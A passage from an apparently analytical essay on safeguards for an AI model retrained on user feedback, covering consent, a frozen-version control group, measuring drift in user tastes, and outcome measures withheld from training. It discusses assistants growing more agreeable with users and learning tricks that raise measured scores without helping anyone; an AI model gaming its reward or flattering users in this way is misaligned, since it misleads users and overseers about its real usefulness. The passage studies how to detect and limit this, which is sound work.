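Some users will get worse replies than they otherwise would have. A company can limit the harm by choosing only between replies it would be willing to give anyone, and by leaving out conversations about topics like medicine or suicide. The results then won't apply to those conversations, where they might matter most.

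Consent is a harder problem. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that experiments on platforms can be ethically fraught, citing a 2014 study in which Facebook changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds. Critics objected that Facebook had not properly asked those users for consent. Asking people to opt in to experiments with an assistant would meet much of that objection. Random assignment among the volunteers would still give a valid comparison, but only for people like them. Volunteers who know that the tone of the replies may vary might also read them more critically.

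### A group on a frozen version

A frozen group is a random set of users who keep the same version of the assistant while everyone else gets the retrained ones. Comparing the two groups reveals slow changes that a comparison of successive versions would miss. The frozen group also provides the second controller for the earlier calculation, if the frozen and retrained versions differ mainly in how they react to users.

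The company can also use the frozen group to test whether the assistant has changed its users' tastes. At the end of the experiment, it gives both groups the same version for a week. If people who had the more agreeable assistant rate this version's ordinary replies lower than the frozen group does, their tastes have moved with exposure. In the linear model of retraining, where taste is 1 + e · a, a group used to a level of 2 would want e units more agreeableness than a group used to a level of 1. The company could therefore estimate e without assuming that nothing else changed between versions. The final swap is also a method transferred from elsewhere, since the A/B tests at Cursor and Meta compared different versions side by side.

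Suppose the company freezes the assistant for 10,000 of its million users, and the time the assistant saves people each week has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 minutes a week. If the retrained versions save 2 more minutes a week, each member of the frozen group loses about 52 minutes over six months, or 8,700 hours in total across the group. They might also miss security fixes, unless the company applies those to both versions. The company also has to pay to keep the old model running. Dissatisfied users may leave one group faster than the other, so the company would also have to follow up the people who left.

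### An outcome measure kept out of training

The last safeguard is to track measures that are never used in the reward, such as whether code still works after 30 days or how students do in an exam without the assistant. This gives the assistant less opportunity to learn tricks that raise these measures without helping anyone. The protection is only partial, because a trick learned from a similar measure, such as practice tests, could carry over to the exam.

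The company must also be careful when it uses the measure to choose between versions. Suppose it tests 20 equally useful versions on a measure with a standard error of 1 point and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 1.9 points too high through luck alone. Measuring the chosen version again on new users removes this error. But if the company makes such choices week after week, it is in effect slowly training on the measure, and it will tend to keep versions that score well because of the measure's faults.

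By keeping the measure out of training, the company gives up some of its best training data, since a tutoring assistant would probably learn more from exam results than from thumbs-ups. The company could train on one kind of result and withhold another, such as using next week's test for training but not the end-of-year exam. It also needs to know what happens after the conversation ends, which may mean asking people for their marks, medical outcomes or tax assessments. Some will refuse, and those with bad results may refuse more often. The company could offer to pay for the information or accept it in a less revealing form, such as whether the tax authority had corrected the return. It would still have to compare response rates between versions, because if one version made people too ashamed to report poor results, it could appear to have improved them.
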